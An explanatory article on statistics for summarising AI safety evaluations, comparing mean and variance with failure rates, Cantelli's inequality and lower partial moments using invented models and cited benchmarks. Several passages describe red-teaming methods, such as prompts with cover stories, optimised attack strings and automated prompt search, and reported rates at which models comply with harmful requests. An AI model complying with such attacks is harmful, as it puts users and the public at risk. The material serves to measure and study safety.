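# How to summarise rare AI safety failures: mean and variance compared with shortfall and tail measures

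## What does a safety evaluation measure, and what must its summary preserve?

A safety evaluation tests how often, and how badly, an AI system does something harmful. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the test usually consists of hundreds or thousands of written requests. Many are for things the model should refuse to provide, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, a phishing email or encouragement to self-harm. Each answer gets a score. Most answers are harmless and a few are very bad, and someone then has to summarise the scores in a few numbers that a developer, customer or regulator can act on.

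Summaries of safety evaluations usually report the average score, the share of answers that fail and, less often, the variance, which measures spread. Lower partial moments, value at risk and expected shortfall, which come from finance and statistics, describe only the bad side of a distribution. The choice of measure matters because two models can have the same average score even when one model's worst answers are far more dangerous than the other's. No summary can recover what the test did not record, so this section starts with how the scores are produced.

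### From prompt to score

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes one large evaluation step by step. The evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed test given to many models under the same conditions, from MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. Its official set has 12,000 confidential prompts (the text a user types in), with 1,000 for each of twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to privacy. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright, while others imitate someone who knows a little about safety measures and adds a cover story, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

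A program sends each prompt to the model, then passes the prompt and answer to an evaluator, which labels the answer "violating" or "nonviolating". The program then converts the percentage of violating answers into a grade. The evaluator is a panel of language models, and people check a small share of its verdicts. MLCommons keeps the panel's make-up secret because a developer who knew it could use the same panel as a filter and get a perfect score for an imperfectly safe model.

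The judge is the person, classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or other language model that scores an answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. It uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the full set of procedures, from choosing prompts to scoring outputs. It advises evaluators who use a language model as judge to give the model a detailed rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each score, and to check its verdicts against human ones on a representative sample.

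That check matters because automated judges can disagree about the same answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3, two openly available models. The prompts were harmful requests with a machine-optimised string of characters attached. On the Llama 3 answers, one judge classified 1.9% of the attacks as successful and another classified 7.7% as successful. The only human annotator, the paper's first author, found that 5.0% had succeeded.

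All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that the annotator had labelled harmful. This pattern is more worrying than the overall amount of disagreement, because any measure of rare failures depends on the harmful answers.

### Scores, losses and failures

A judge can score an answer on a coarse or a fine scale. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses three scales: a yes-or-no label for whether an attack succeeded, a five-level label that shows which answers are worse than others, and a finer ten-point score. AI agents use software tools as well as writing text, and *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) has judges grade their actions on seven levels of severity.

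The level of detail in a judge's scores limits what any summary can show. If the judge records only pass or fail, a rude joke and a working bomb recipe are recorded identically, and the record shows only the share of failures. An analyst can still compute an average or a variance, but both are determined entirely by that share.

The definitions below assume a finer judge, which gives each answer a *safety score* $s$ from 0 (most harmful) to 1 (harmless). The *loss* is $1 - s$, which is convenient because the finance literature usually works with losses. Some judges already give higher scores to more harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with 1 the most harmful, and they counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher.

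Counting failures requires a cut-off, such as their 0.75. On the safety-score scale, the *threshold* $\tau$ is the score below which an answer counts as a failure, and the *failure rate* is the share of answers below it. When the prompts are deliberate attacks, researchers usually call this rate the attack success rate. The *severity* of a failed answer with score $s$ is its distance below the threshold, $\tau - s$. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that scores 0.10 has a severity of 0.40, and an answer that scores 0.49 also fails, with a severity of 0.01.

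Evaluators should fix the threshold before they test, because moving it afterwards can change the result a good deal. Wan and colleagues applied different thresholds to the same set of ratings, which one judge had given on a scale from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when they counted every rating of 3 or more as a success, and 1.3% when they counted only ratings of 5.

Which outputs count as falling below the threshold is a separate decision, and it can favour one model over another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition of failure (harmful answers only) with broader ones that add non-refusals and then gibberish. Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases but produced essentially no gibberish, so it looks worse when non-refusals count as failures. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of cases, so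 it looks worse when gibberish is included.

The remaining definitions describe the whole list of scores. For $n$ answers with scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the *mean* and the *variance* are

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2 .$$

The mean is the ordinary average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the *standard deviation* is its square root, which is in the same units as the score. Two answers that score 0.9 and 0.7 have a mean of 0.8. Each score is 0.1 from the mean, so the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.1.

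All of this arithmetic assumes that the step from 0.5 to 0.4 is the same amount of harm as the step from 0.2 to 0.1. That assumption is often shaky. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) object that severity scales often leave unclear whether neighbouring levels represent comparable increments of harm. This problem affects any measure that averages severities, but the failure rate mostly avoids it because it needs only a meaningful threshold.

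### Rare and one-sided

Safety scores have a lopsided distribution. A harmless answer scores at or near 1, the maximum. If a model typically scores 0.9, an answer can score at most 0.1 higher but up to 0.9 lower. The scores of a well-behaved model therefore cluster near 1, with a thin *tail* (the sparse stretch of extreme outcomes at the end of a distribution) running down towards 0. "One-sided" means that only the tail on one side is a concern.

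Current developers report results like this. In the August 2025 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that violated its usage policy, give or take 0.29 percentage points. Roughly one response in eighty was therefore not harmless. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again described harmless response rates on such single requests as high.

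A failure is rare only relative to a given set of prompts. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker who adapts to a specific model would get a substantially higher share of unsafe answers than their benchmark does. They also report a preliminary result from the testing company PRISM Eval, whose automated search raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. An ordinary failure rate is enough to show the problem at 78%, but failures are harder to summarise when they are few.

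Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that in this case a 99.9% benchmark score carries less information than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because those are the cases a safety claim has to rule out. One could reply that a small enough failure rate makes the failures negligible whatever they are. The reply runs into the scale at which people use these systems. Suppose that each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer and that users send a million queries a day. The expected number of harmful answers, meaning the average over many days, is

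$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 1 \text{ per day.}$$

Angell and colleagues use these same figures, in a footnote whose formula runs together two quantities that are worth keeping apart. One is the expected number of failures, which is 1. The other is the chance of at least one failure on a given day, which, if the queries fail independently of one another, is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63 .$$

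The expected number of failures per day and the probability of at least one are nearly equal when the expected number is far below 1. They differ here because about a quarter of days have two or more failures, while more than a third have none. Even so, the failure that looked negligible occurs on most days. A million queries a day is also a modest volume, and at a billion a day the same failure probability gives a thousand harmful answers daily.

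A test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. Even a test with 12,000 prompts, the size of AILuminate's official set, would have only about a 1.2% chance of finding one such failure.

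Whether a one-in-a-million failure is alarming depends on its severity. If a system handles a million conversations a day, most operators would tolerate one insulting reply a day, but usable protocols for biological weapons at the same rate could lead to a catastrophe.

### Three invented models

Real evaluations mix all of these difficulties, so measures are easier to compare on made-up data. Suppose three models each give 1,000 answers and the threshold is 0.5.

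| Model | Number of answers | Safety score | Loss | Failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 980 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no |
| A | 20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | yes |
| B | 500 | 0.996 | 0.004 | no |
| B | 500 | 0.772 | 0.228 | no |
| C | 920 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no |
| C | 80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | yes |

Model A is the worrying kind of system. It is steady and harmless nearly all the time, but its rare failures score close to the bottom of the scale. Model C fails more often, but its failures score only slightly below the threshold. Model B never fails. Half its answers are almost perfect and the other half are only decent. Its scores have unusual decimals so that a comparison with Model A comes out exactly.

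For now we treat the 1,000 answers as all the answers each model would ever produce. Model A's share of bad answers is then known exactly, and differences between measures come from the measures alone. In practice the answers would be a sample from a much larger number of possible ones, so a failure rate based on twenty failures, or eighty, would be an estimate with some error.

### What the reader of a summary may want to know

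Model A fails less often than Model C, but its failures are more severe on average. Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a bad event together with the severity of its consequences, and Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to adopt this definition. Combining the two into a single number requires deciding how many mild failures count as much as one grave failure, and different measures set that ratio differently. Somebody choosing a model for a children's homework app and somebody screening for weapons knowledge would probably not agree on the ratio.

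Ghosh and colleagues list three major sources of uncertainty: a different draw of prompts might have been easier or harder for a particular model, the judge makes mistakes, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. They considered the judge's mistakes the largest source in their own benchmark. A larger test reduces the error from the draw of prompts, but it doesn't correct a judge that systematically misclassifies one kind of answer.

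Some readers only want to know whether a model meets a standard. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires that at most 0.1% of answers violate the policy, which allows twelve violations on 12,000 prompts. A rule like that needs a measure, a limit and a decision about how much doubt to accept near the limit. It can also leave out things other readers care about, since twelve mildly improper answers and twelve disastrous ones earn the same grade.

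The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises choosing summary statistics according to their purpose, using the mean to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. Its guidance mainly covers capability tests and excludes adversarial safety testing, but the same principle applies there. The guidance does not specify which worst-case statistic to use or how much a mean or variance would miss.

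## What do the mean and the variance say about rare failures?

The three invented models are simple enough to show exactly how much a mean and a variance miss. Model A gives 980 answers that score 0.90 and 20 that score 0.10, so its mean is

$$0.98 \times 0.90 + 0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.884 .$$

Its good answers lie 0.016 above that mean and its failures lie 0.784 below it. The variance is therefore

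$$0.98 \times 0.016^2 + 0.02 \times 0.784^2 = 0.012544 ,$$

and the standard deviation is 0.112. Model B's two scores, 0.996 and 0.772, also average 0.884, and each lies 0.112 from the average. Its standard deviation is 0.112 as well.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.884 | 0.112 | 2% |
| B | 0.884 | 0.112 | 0% |
| C | 0.860 | 0.136 | 8% |

Somebody who sees only the mean and standard deviation can't tell A from B, and would rank C below both despite its milder failures.

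The variance doesn't show the difference because it squares every deviation from the mean, which removes the sign. In Model A, the twenty failures account for 98% of the variance. In Model B, half of the variance comes from the answers that are nearly perfect. An improvement can also increase the variance. A model that always scored 0.772 would have a variance of zero, and raising the scores of half its answers to 0.996 would turn it into Model B.

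*Downside Risk-Aware Equilibria for Strategic Decision-Making* (Slumbers, Evans and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection in game theory, where a player who limits variance also limits unusually large gains. It replaces variance with lower partial moments, which count only shortfalls below a threshold. Some safety evaluations still report spread. *SHARP* (2026), which scores language models for social harm, reports volatility alongside expected risk and the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. That seems reasonable, because readers can use the tail average to check whether the spread comes from bad outcomes.

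### Pass-or-fail scores and rare losses

If the judge records only pass (1) or fail (0), the variance adds nothing to the failure rate $p$. The mean is $1-p$, a failure lies $1-p$ below it, and a pass lies $p$ above it, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p) .$$

The variance doesn't quite determine the failure rate $p$, because a model that fails 2% of the time and one that fails 98% of the time both have a variance of 0.0196.

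With finer scores, the variance does carry some information about severity. Suppose a model causes a loss of size $L$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise causes none. Then

$$\text{mean loss} = \varepsilon L, \qquad \text{variance} = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)L^2 \approx \varepsilon L^2 .$$

Doubling the size of the loss doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. A loss of 0.5 on one answer in 100 and a loss of 1 on one answer in 200 both have a mean of 0.005, but the variance is about 0.0025 for the first and 0.0050 for the second. So if rare failures are the only source of variation and the mean is the same, the variance is higher when the failures are rarer and more severe. Real answers also vary in harmless ways, and that can produce the same variance, as in Model B.

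### The most that a mean and a variance can establish

Together, the two numbers do limit how often a model can fail. The limit comes from Cantelli's inequality, which the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli published in 1928. For scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a threshold $\tau$ below the mean,

$$P(s \le \tau) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tau)^2} .$$

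Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, give a short proof. Let $Z = (\mu - s)/\sigma$ be the number of standard deviations by which an answer falls below the mean, and let $v = (\mu-\tau)/\sigma$ be the distance from the mean to the threshold in the same units. Now consider the quantity

$$\left(\frac{1+vZ}{1+v^2}\right)^2 .$$

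It is never negative, and it is at least 1 for every answer at or below the threshold, so its average is at least the share of such answers. Because $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, that average equals $1/(1+v^2)$, which is the right-hand side of the inequality in different notation.

For Models A and B the limit is

$$\frac{0.012544}{0.012544 + 0.384^2} = 0.0784 ,$$

or 7.84%. For Model C it is 12.4%. The true failure rates are 2%, 0% and 8%.

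A mean of 0.884 and a standard deviation of 0.112 are compatible with any failure rate from zero to just under 7.84%, and no calculation from those two numbers alone can narrow that range. For example, a model that scored just under 0.5 on about 7.8% of its answers and about 0.917 on the rest would have practically the same mean and standard deviation as A and B.

Model A is itself a worst case, though at a lower threshold. Its failures score 0.10, seven standard deviations below the mean. Cantelli's limit there is $1/(1+49)$, or 2%, and exactly 2% of Model A's answers score 0.10. Ion and colleagues show that only a distribution with two values, such as Model A's, can reach the limit.

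Analysts can get a tighter limit by assuming more about the distribution, but rare safety failures are likely to violate the usual assumptions. A bell curve with Model A's mean and standard deviation would put only 0.03% of answers below 0.5, and fewer than one in 700 billion at or below 0.10. A weaker assumption is that the distribution has a single peak. Ion and colleagues prove that the limit is then four-ninths of Cantelli's, provided the threshold is far enough from the mean. That would allow at most 0.9% of answers to score 0.10 or lower, but 2% of Model A's answers do. Model A exceeds the limit because its failures form a second cluster, as one would expect when a model either refuses a dangerous request or complies with it.

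There is still a serious argument for using the mean and variance. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) train simulated agents by trial and error and want to keep the chance of exceeding a safety limit very small. Methods that count violations, or average only the worst runs, have little data to work with when violations are rare. Cantelli's inequality bounds the chance of a violation using the mean and variance, which are estimated from every run, so the estimate is steadier. In their experiments, the method based on it was the only one that reliably met the safety limit in every environment.

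Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that, in exchange for that steadiness, the method rejects some agents that are safe enough. This would be a serious drawback in a safety evaluation. At a threshold of 0.5, a model with a mean of 0.884 would need a standard deviation of about 0.012 or less for Cantelli's inequality to guarantee that it meets AILuminate's 0.1% limit for the top grade. Model B never fails, but its standard deviation is nine times too large.

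The steadiness also depends on where the variance comes from. Tangri and Calliess claim it for settings where costs are dense, meaning that most runs incur some cost. Nearly all of Model A's variance comes from 2% of its answers, so a test that includes none of those answers will greatly underestimate the variance.

### A variance of zero

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 new answers from a model that behaves like A, and each answer independently has a 2% chance of being one of the bad ones. The chance that none of them is bad is

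$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13 .$$

In that case all 100 answers score 0.90, so the sample mean is 0.90 and the sample variance is zero. Cantelli's formula, applied to these estimates, gives a failure rate of zero. A similar sample from Model B would probably have a mean near 0.884 and a standard deviation near 0.112. The evaluator would conclude that A is better on average and perfectly consistent.

The sample has a further 27% chance of containing exactly one bad answer, in which case the sample variance is about half the true variance. So in roughly two tests out of five, the sample variance is zero or far too low. A low variance in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that severe failures are absent, and it is weakest for the kind of model that evaluators should worry about most.

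### Where the variance keeps its use

Evaluators need the variance for a different job, which is to work out how precisely they have measured the mean. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that every evaluation report the standard error, an estimate of how far a sample average typically lies from the true one. For $n$ independent answers it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{n}} .$$

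With 1,000 answers from a model like A, the standard error is about 0.0035. A 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method that covers the true value 95% of the time, runs from about 0.877 to 0.891. This range describes uncertainty about the mean, and individual answers can still fall far from 0.88. Collecting four times as many answers would halve the standard error without making the model any safer.

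For pass-or-fail scores the formula becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so the variance is useful for calculating the standard error, although it added nothing as a measure of risk. Miller also separates the variance of scores into differences between questions and random differences between repeated answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces only the random part, so a test with too few questions remains imprecise however often the evaluator repeats them.

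The formula assumes independent questions, but test sets often contain groups of related ones. If the answers within a group always agree, the group counts as only one observation. When Miller corrected for such groups in real results from a reading-comprehension test, the standard error became about three times as large. A safety test that rewords the same forbidden request fifty times has the same problem.

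Small samples cause another problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case of the 100 answers without a failure, the standard error is zero, which would imply that the failure rate is known exactly. Exact intervals, calculated from the probabilities of the possible failure counts, avoid this mistake.

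### The case for expected harm

The mean has a better defence than its performance on Models A and B suggests. Suppose each score recorded the real harm done by an answer, in units such as injuries or money lost, and suppose that harms add up, so that two equal injuries are twice as bad as one. If the average harm per answer is $\bar{h}$, then

$$\text{expected total harm over } N \text{ uses} = N \times \bar{h} .$$

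Someone who wants to minimise expected total harm should choose the model with the lowest average harm and needs no other number, because the average already includes rare disasters in proportion to their size and probability. This is true even if failures tend to happen together.

The invented safety scores clearly aren't proportional to harm. Model A's mean loss is 0.116, and 0.098 of that comes from its harmless answers, each of which loses 0.10 for falling short of a perfect score. If these losses measured harm, 980 harmless answers would have done more than five times as much damage as 20 severe failures. Suppose that harmless answers do no harm, each of Model C's failures does 1 unit and each of Model A's does 1,000. The average harm per answer is then 0.08 for C and 20 for A. Model A is 250 times as harmful, so its better average safety score is misleading because of the units, not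 the averaging.

Finding the right units is hard because most scales have a maximum. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, grades each harmful answer on four components worth up to 25 points each: how complete the answer is, how easy it is to carry out, how accessible the materials are and how far it goes beyond published knowledge. It reports the average severity of compliant answers, the share of requests the model did not comply with, and an expected harm that counts every non-compliant response as zero. Reporting severity and the non-compliance rate separately is better than reporting only the expected harm. But no component measures how many people would be hurt, so a recipe that threatens one household could score as high as one that threatens a city.

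Evaluators can avoid assigning numerical values to harms by reporting how many answers fall into each severity category. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which trains models to give safe partial help instead of refusing, uses four levels that combine the severity of an answer with the likelihood of real-world harm. Its models' failures tended to be less severe than those of models trained to refuse, a difference that a failure rate alone would have hidden. Paté-Cornell's 2025 guide to quantitative risk analysis for Stanford's Hoover Institution likewise describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes. A distribution takes more space to report than a mean, but it lets readers decide for themselves how much weight to give grave harms.

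Even if harms could be measured in perfect units, it may not make sense to add them together. A catastrophe that ends a company or a civilisation can happen only once. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the formula gives an expected total of ten catastrophes in ten million queries, although at most one can happen. Navaie argues that anyone who claims a system is safe bears a heavier burden of proof when the harm is irreversible. He points out that nuclear regulators don't judge a plant by its expected outcome, and that commercial aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. He offers the aviation figure only as an analogy, since AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate a target.

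Giving irreversible harms very large values may be right in principle, but it makes expected harm almost impossible to measure. For example, if a harm of 1,000,000 units has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each answer, the true average is 1 unit per answer. A test of 12,000 answers cannot produce an average close to 1. It will almost certainly miss the harm and give an average of 0, and if it catches one case, the average will be about 83.

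Failures that happen together can raise the variance without changing the mean. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system that has a 2% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4. If all the hospitals use the same model and one flaw affects all of them, there is a 2% chance that all 1,000 fail at once, and otherwise none does. The expected number is still 20, but the standard deviation is 140. If 1,000 simultaneous failures do more harm than 1,000 separate ones, because no hospital can take another's patients, the average is misleading, and expected harm is higher than a test of single answers would suggest.

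The same issue arose in financial theory. In UBS's profile *Harry Markowitz*, the economist who made variance central to portfolio theory recalls that the theory he had read assumed risk would average out across enough separate investments. He says anyone who had lived through a stock market crash could see that risks are correlated and the total risk doesn't go to zero.

### Weighting severity by likelihood

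Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, keep the expectation and try to bring it closer to harm in the world. They object that evaluations treat every harmful answer as equally dangerous, regardless of whether anyone could act on it. Their measure is

$$\text{Expected Harm} = \text{Severity} \times P(\text{execution} \mid \text{model response}) ,$$

where execution means that the user actually carries out the harmful act. They assume that execution becomes less likely as it takes more expertise, equipment, time or legal risk. A language model rates both this cost and the severity from 1 to 5, and people checked a sample of the cost ratings.

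Chen and colleagues found that models tend to refuse requests for costly acts, such as building a nuclear weapon, more reliably than requests for less costly ones, a pattern they call inverse risk calibration. On the benchmark SORRY-Bench, one of OpenAI's openly available models complied with 34.4% of requests for the least costly acts at the middle severity level and with none for the most costly acts at that level. Harmful prompts in two large collections of real conversations had average costs of 1.35 and 1.13. Prompts in four common safety benchmarks were on average 1.47 times as costly, so the benchmarks over-represent acts that few real users ask about.

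To find out why, Chen and colleagues examined the internal activity of a small Llama model. The signal associated with refusal generally grew stronger with severity, but it was strong for both the lowest-cost and highest-cost acts and weaker in between. They conclude that the refusal mechanism effectively does not track cost, which is a strong claim to base on a U-shaped pattern in one model.

Their measure also has the same problem with units. On a five-point scale, a catastrophe counts only five times as much as the mildest harm. If it were really a million times worse, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of execution would carry a hundred times the expected harm of a certain mild act. It might then be right for models to refuse requests about nuclear weapons most firmly. The comparison at the middle severity level is harder to dismiss, because the severity rating there is the same and only the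 likelihood of execution differs.

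## How do lower partial moments measure shortfall below a threshold?

A mean lets good answers offset terrible ones, and a variance rises with unusually good answers as well as bad ones. Lower partial moments avoid both problems because they count every answer at or above the threshold as zero. Economists developed them between the 1950s and the 1970s for investors who cared more about avoiding a bad result than about the spread of all possible results.

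### Roy, Markowitz, Bawa and Fishburn

According to *Comment*, a note on safety-first investing (Cambridge University Press, online 2009), no analytical theory before 1952 satisfactorily explained why investors spread their money over several assets. Two economists published explanations that year. Harry Markowitz described an investor who weighs a portfolio's expected return against its variance. A. D. Roy described one who wants above all to survive economically and so picks the portfolio with the smallest probability of disaster, a rule economists call "safety first". Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) set out the rule's conditions in *Roy's Safety-First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*. The investor names a disaster level of wealth beforehand, stays within a budget, and considers only portfolios whose expected final wealth is at least that level.

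Investors rarely know the full distribution of returns, but they can bound the probability of disaster with Cantelli's inequality. The bound is lowest for the portfolio with the largest value of $(\mu - \tau)/\sigma$, where $\tau$ is the disaster level. For the three invented models, with $\tau = 0.5$, this ratio is about 3.4 for A and B and 2.7 for C, so it doesn't distinguish A from B. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) adapts Roy's rule to returns that don't follow a bell curve, using an approximation that accounts for more of the distribution's shape. An evaluator who has every score can count the failures instead.

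Markowitz himself had doubts about variance. In his 1959 book on portfolio selection, he discussed the *semivariance*, which averages the squared deviations only on the bad side of either the mean or a fixed target. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *A Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm with Downside Risk Constraints*, quote him as finding it more plausible than variance because it concerns only adverse deviations. Computation was an obstacle because, as Slumbers and colleagues explain, finding the best portfolio requires a hard-to-obtain estimate of how each pair of assets falls short together. Summarising one model's scores avoids this difficulty because it involves no pairs of assets.

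Roy's rule doesn't account for how bad a disaster is, while the semivariance always squares the size of the miss. Vijay Bawa (1975) and Peter Fishburn (1977) developed a family of measures that includes both. *Comparing downside risk measures for heavy tailed distributions* gives the same history. Bawa wanted to rank risky prospects without knowing each investor's exact preferences. Fishburn wanted a model for people who think of risk as missing a target but disagree about how much the size of the miss matters.

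### The definition, one order at a time

For a threshold $\tau$ and an order $k$, the lower partial moment (LPM) of the scores is

$$\mathrm{LPM}_k(\tau) = E\left[\max(0,\ \tau - s)^k\right] ,$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all answers. An analyst subtracts each score from the threshold, replaces negative results with zero, raises the rest to the power $k$ and averages over every answer, including the harmless ones. When $k = 0$, each failure contributes 1 and every other answer contributes 0.

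The lower partial moment of order 0 is the failure rate. The attack success rate in ordinary safety benchmarks is therefore already one-sided, because it doesn't depend on how good the successful answers are. But it also doesn't measure how severe the failures are. GlobalCapital's *Portfolio Optimization* gives an example of two portfolios with the same probability of missing a target return. The expected miss is small for one, while the other has an entirely different expected return when it misses.

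A developer judged only on the failure rate has no reason to make failures less severe. Suppose Model C's developer fixed one of the model's 80 failures but made the other 79 as severe as Model A's. The failure rate would still improve, from 8% to 7.9%.

Raising the order doesn't help if the judge records only pass (1) or fail (0). Every failure then has the same severity, $\tau$, so with a failure rate of $p$,

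$$\mathrm{LPM}_k(\tau) = p\,\tau^k .$$

Whatever the order, the models come out in the same ranking as they do by failure rate.

With finer scores, order 1 gives the *mean shortfall*. If $m$ of the $n$ answers fail, only those $m$ contribute to the sum, so

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\ \tau - s_i) \;=\; \frac{m}{n} \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{failures}} (\tau - s_i) .$$

The right-hand side is the failure rate times the average severity of a failure. Model A has $0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.008$ and Model C has $0.08 \times 0.10 = 0.008$. A reader who sees only 0.008 can't tell the two models apart, so it is better to report the failure rate and average severity separately. Mean shortfall is different from expected shortfall, which averages the losses in a fixed worst fraction of outcomes.

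If the threshold is 1, every imperfect answer falls short, and the mean shortfall equals the average loss, which is 0.116 for Model A. An evaluator who reports the average score is therefore in effect using order 1 with the strictest possible threshold. Harmless answers made up most of Model A's average loss because this threshold counts every imperfect answer.

Order 2 squares each shortfall before averaging. The result is the failure rate times the average squared severity, which can be split further:

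$$\mathrm{LPM}_2(\tau) = \text{failure rate} \times \left[(\text{average severity})^2 + \text{variance of severity among failures}\right] .$$

The order-2 moment therefore rises when failures are more severe on average or vary more in severity. If half of Model A's failures had a severity of 0.30 and the other half 0.50, its mean shortfall would stay at 0.008, but its order-2 moment would rise from 0.0032 to 0.0034.

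| Model | $k=0$ (failure rate) | $k=1$ (mean shortfall) | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.0032 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |

Lower partial moments clearly separate Model B from Model A, which the mean and standard deviation could not do. The ranking of A and C depends on the order. A looks better at order 0, the two tie at order 1, and C looks better at order 2. At order $k$, A's value is $4^{k-1}$ times C's, so this ratio keeps growing with $k$.

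The order 1 moment, or mean shortfall, could be useful for AI agents, which act in many steps, because the shortfall of a total is never more than the sum of the shortfalls of its parts, provided the thresholds for the parts add up to the threshold for the total. Spooner and Savani use this property to train simulated agents to limit their mean shortfall. Suppose an agent takes two steps, with a threshold of 0.5 for each, and the steps score 0.3 and 0.9. The total of 1.2 is above the combined threshold of 1.0, but the step-by-step shortfalls add up to 0.2. The sum is a cautious upper limit on the total's shortfall, and it may be the better measure for safety, since a harmless second step doesn't undo a harmful first one.

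### What the order expresses

At order $k$, a failure that is $r$ times as severe as another counts $r^k$ times as much. Model A's failures are four times as severe as Model C's, so each counts as much as one of C's failures at order 0, four at order 1 and sixteen at order 2. C has exactly four times as many failures as A, so the two models tie at order 1.

Fishburn treated the order as a description of a person's attitude to risk. Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980) restate his account in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*. An order below 1 suits somebody who cares mainly about whether they miss the target and little about the size of the miss. Below the target, this person is risk-seeking and will gamble on a larger loss for a chance of having none. An order above 1 suits somebody who regards small misses as harmless compared with large ones. Below the target, this person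 is risk-averse and prefers the certain smaller loss.

Laughhunn and colleagues then measured the order for real people, building on Fishburn's suggestions. A computer program offered managers choices such as a certain loss of $10 or an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. A manager who gambled had an order below 1. The program then raised the probability $p$ of the $20 loss, adjusting the other outcome so that both options kept the same average, until the manager was indifferent. At that point the two options carry equal risk in Fishburn's model, so

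$$10^k = p \times 20^k, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad k = \frac{\log(1/p)}{\log 2} .$$

Someone who became indifferent at $p = 0.7$ would have an order of about 0.5. For managers who had preferred the certain loss, the program used a different series of choices to measure orders above 1.

Of the 224 managers who gave usable answers, 71% were risk-seeking as long as no loss was ruinous. Laughhunn and colleagues also gave 75 of them choices that included a possible ruinous loss. They told these managers to assume that losing $20 million on one choice would cause their firm severe liquidity problems and possibly bankruptcy, and 64% of these managers switched to risk-averse choices.

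We can't use business managers' hypothetical choices about money to decide how much weight a harmful AI answer deserves. But their switch suggests that one order may not describe even a single person's attitude to everything from embarrassment to ruin. A safety evaluation that covers both rude jokes and weapons has that range, so it would be sensible to report such different hazards separately instead of looking for one order that suits them all.

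Evaluators could use the same method by asking whoever will act on the results how many failures of severity 0.10 are as bad as one of severity 0.40. An answer of 4 implies an order of 1, 8 implies 1.5 and 16 implies 2. Asking about several other pairs of severities would show whether a single order fits all the answers.

Using a high order is a poor way to correct a scale that understates catastrophes, and it would be simpler to give the worst failures more realistic values. If a failure of severity 0.50 were really a million times as harmful as one of severity 0.10, the order would have to be about 8.6 to reflect that, and the result would then depend almost entirely on the few worst answers in the sample.

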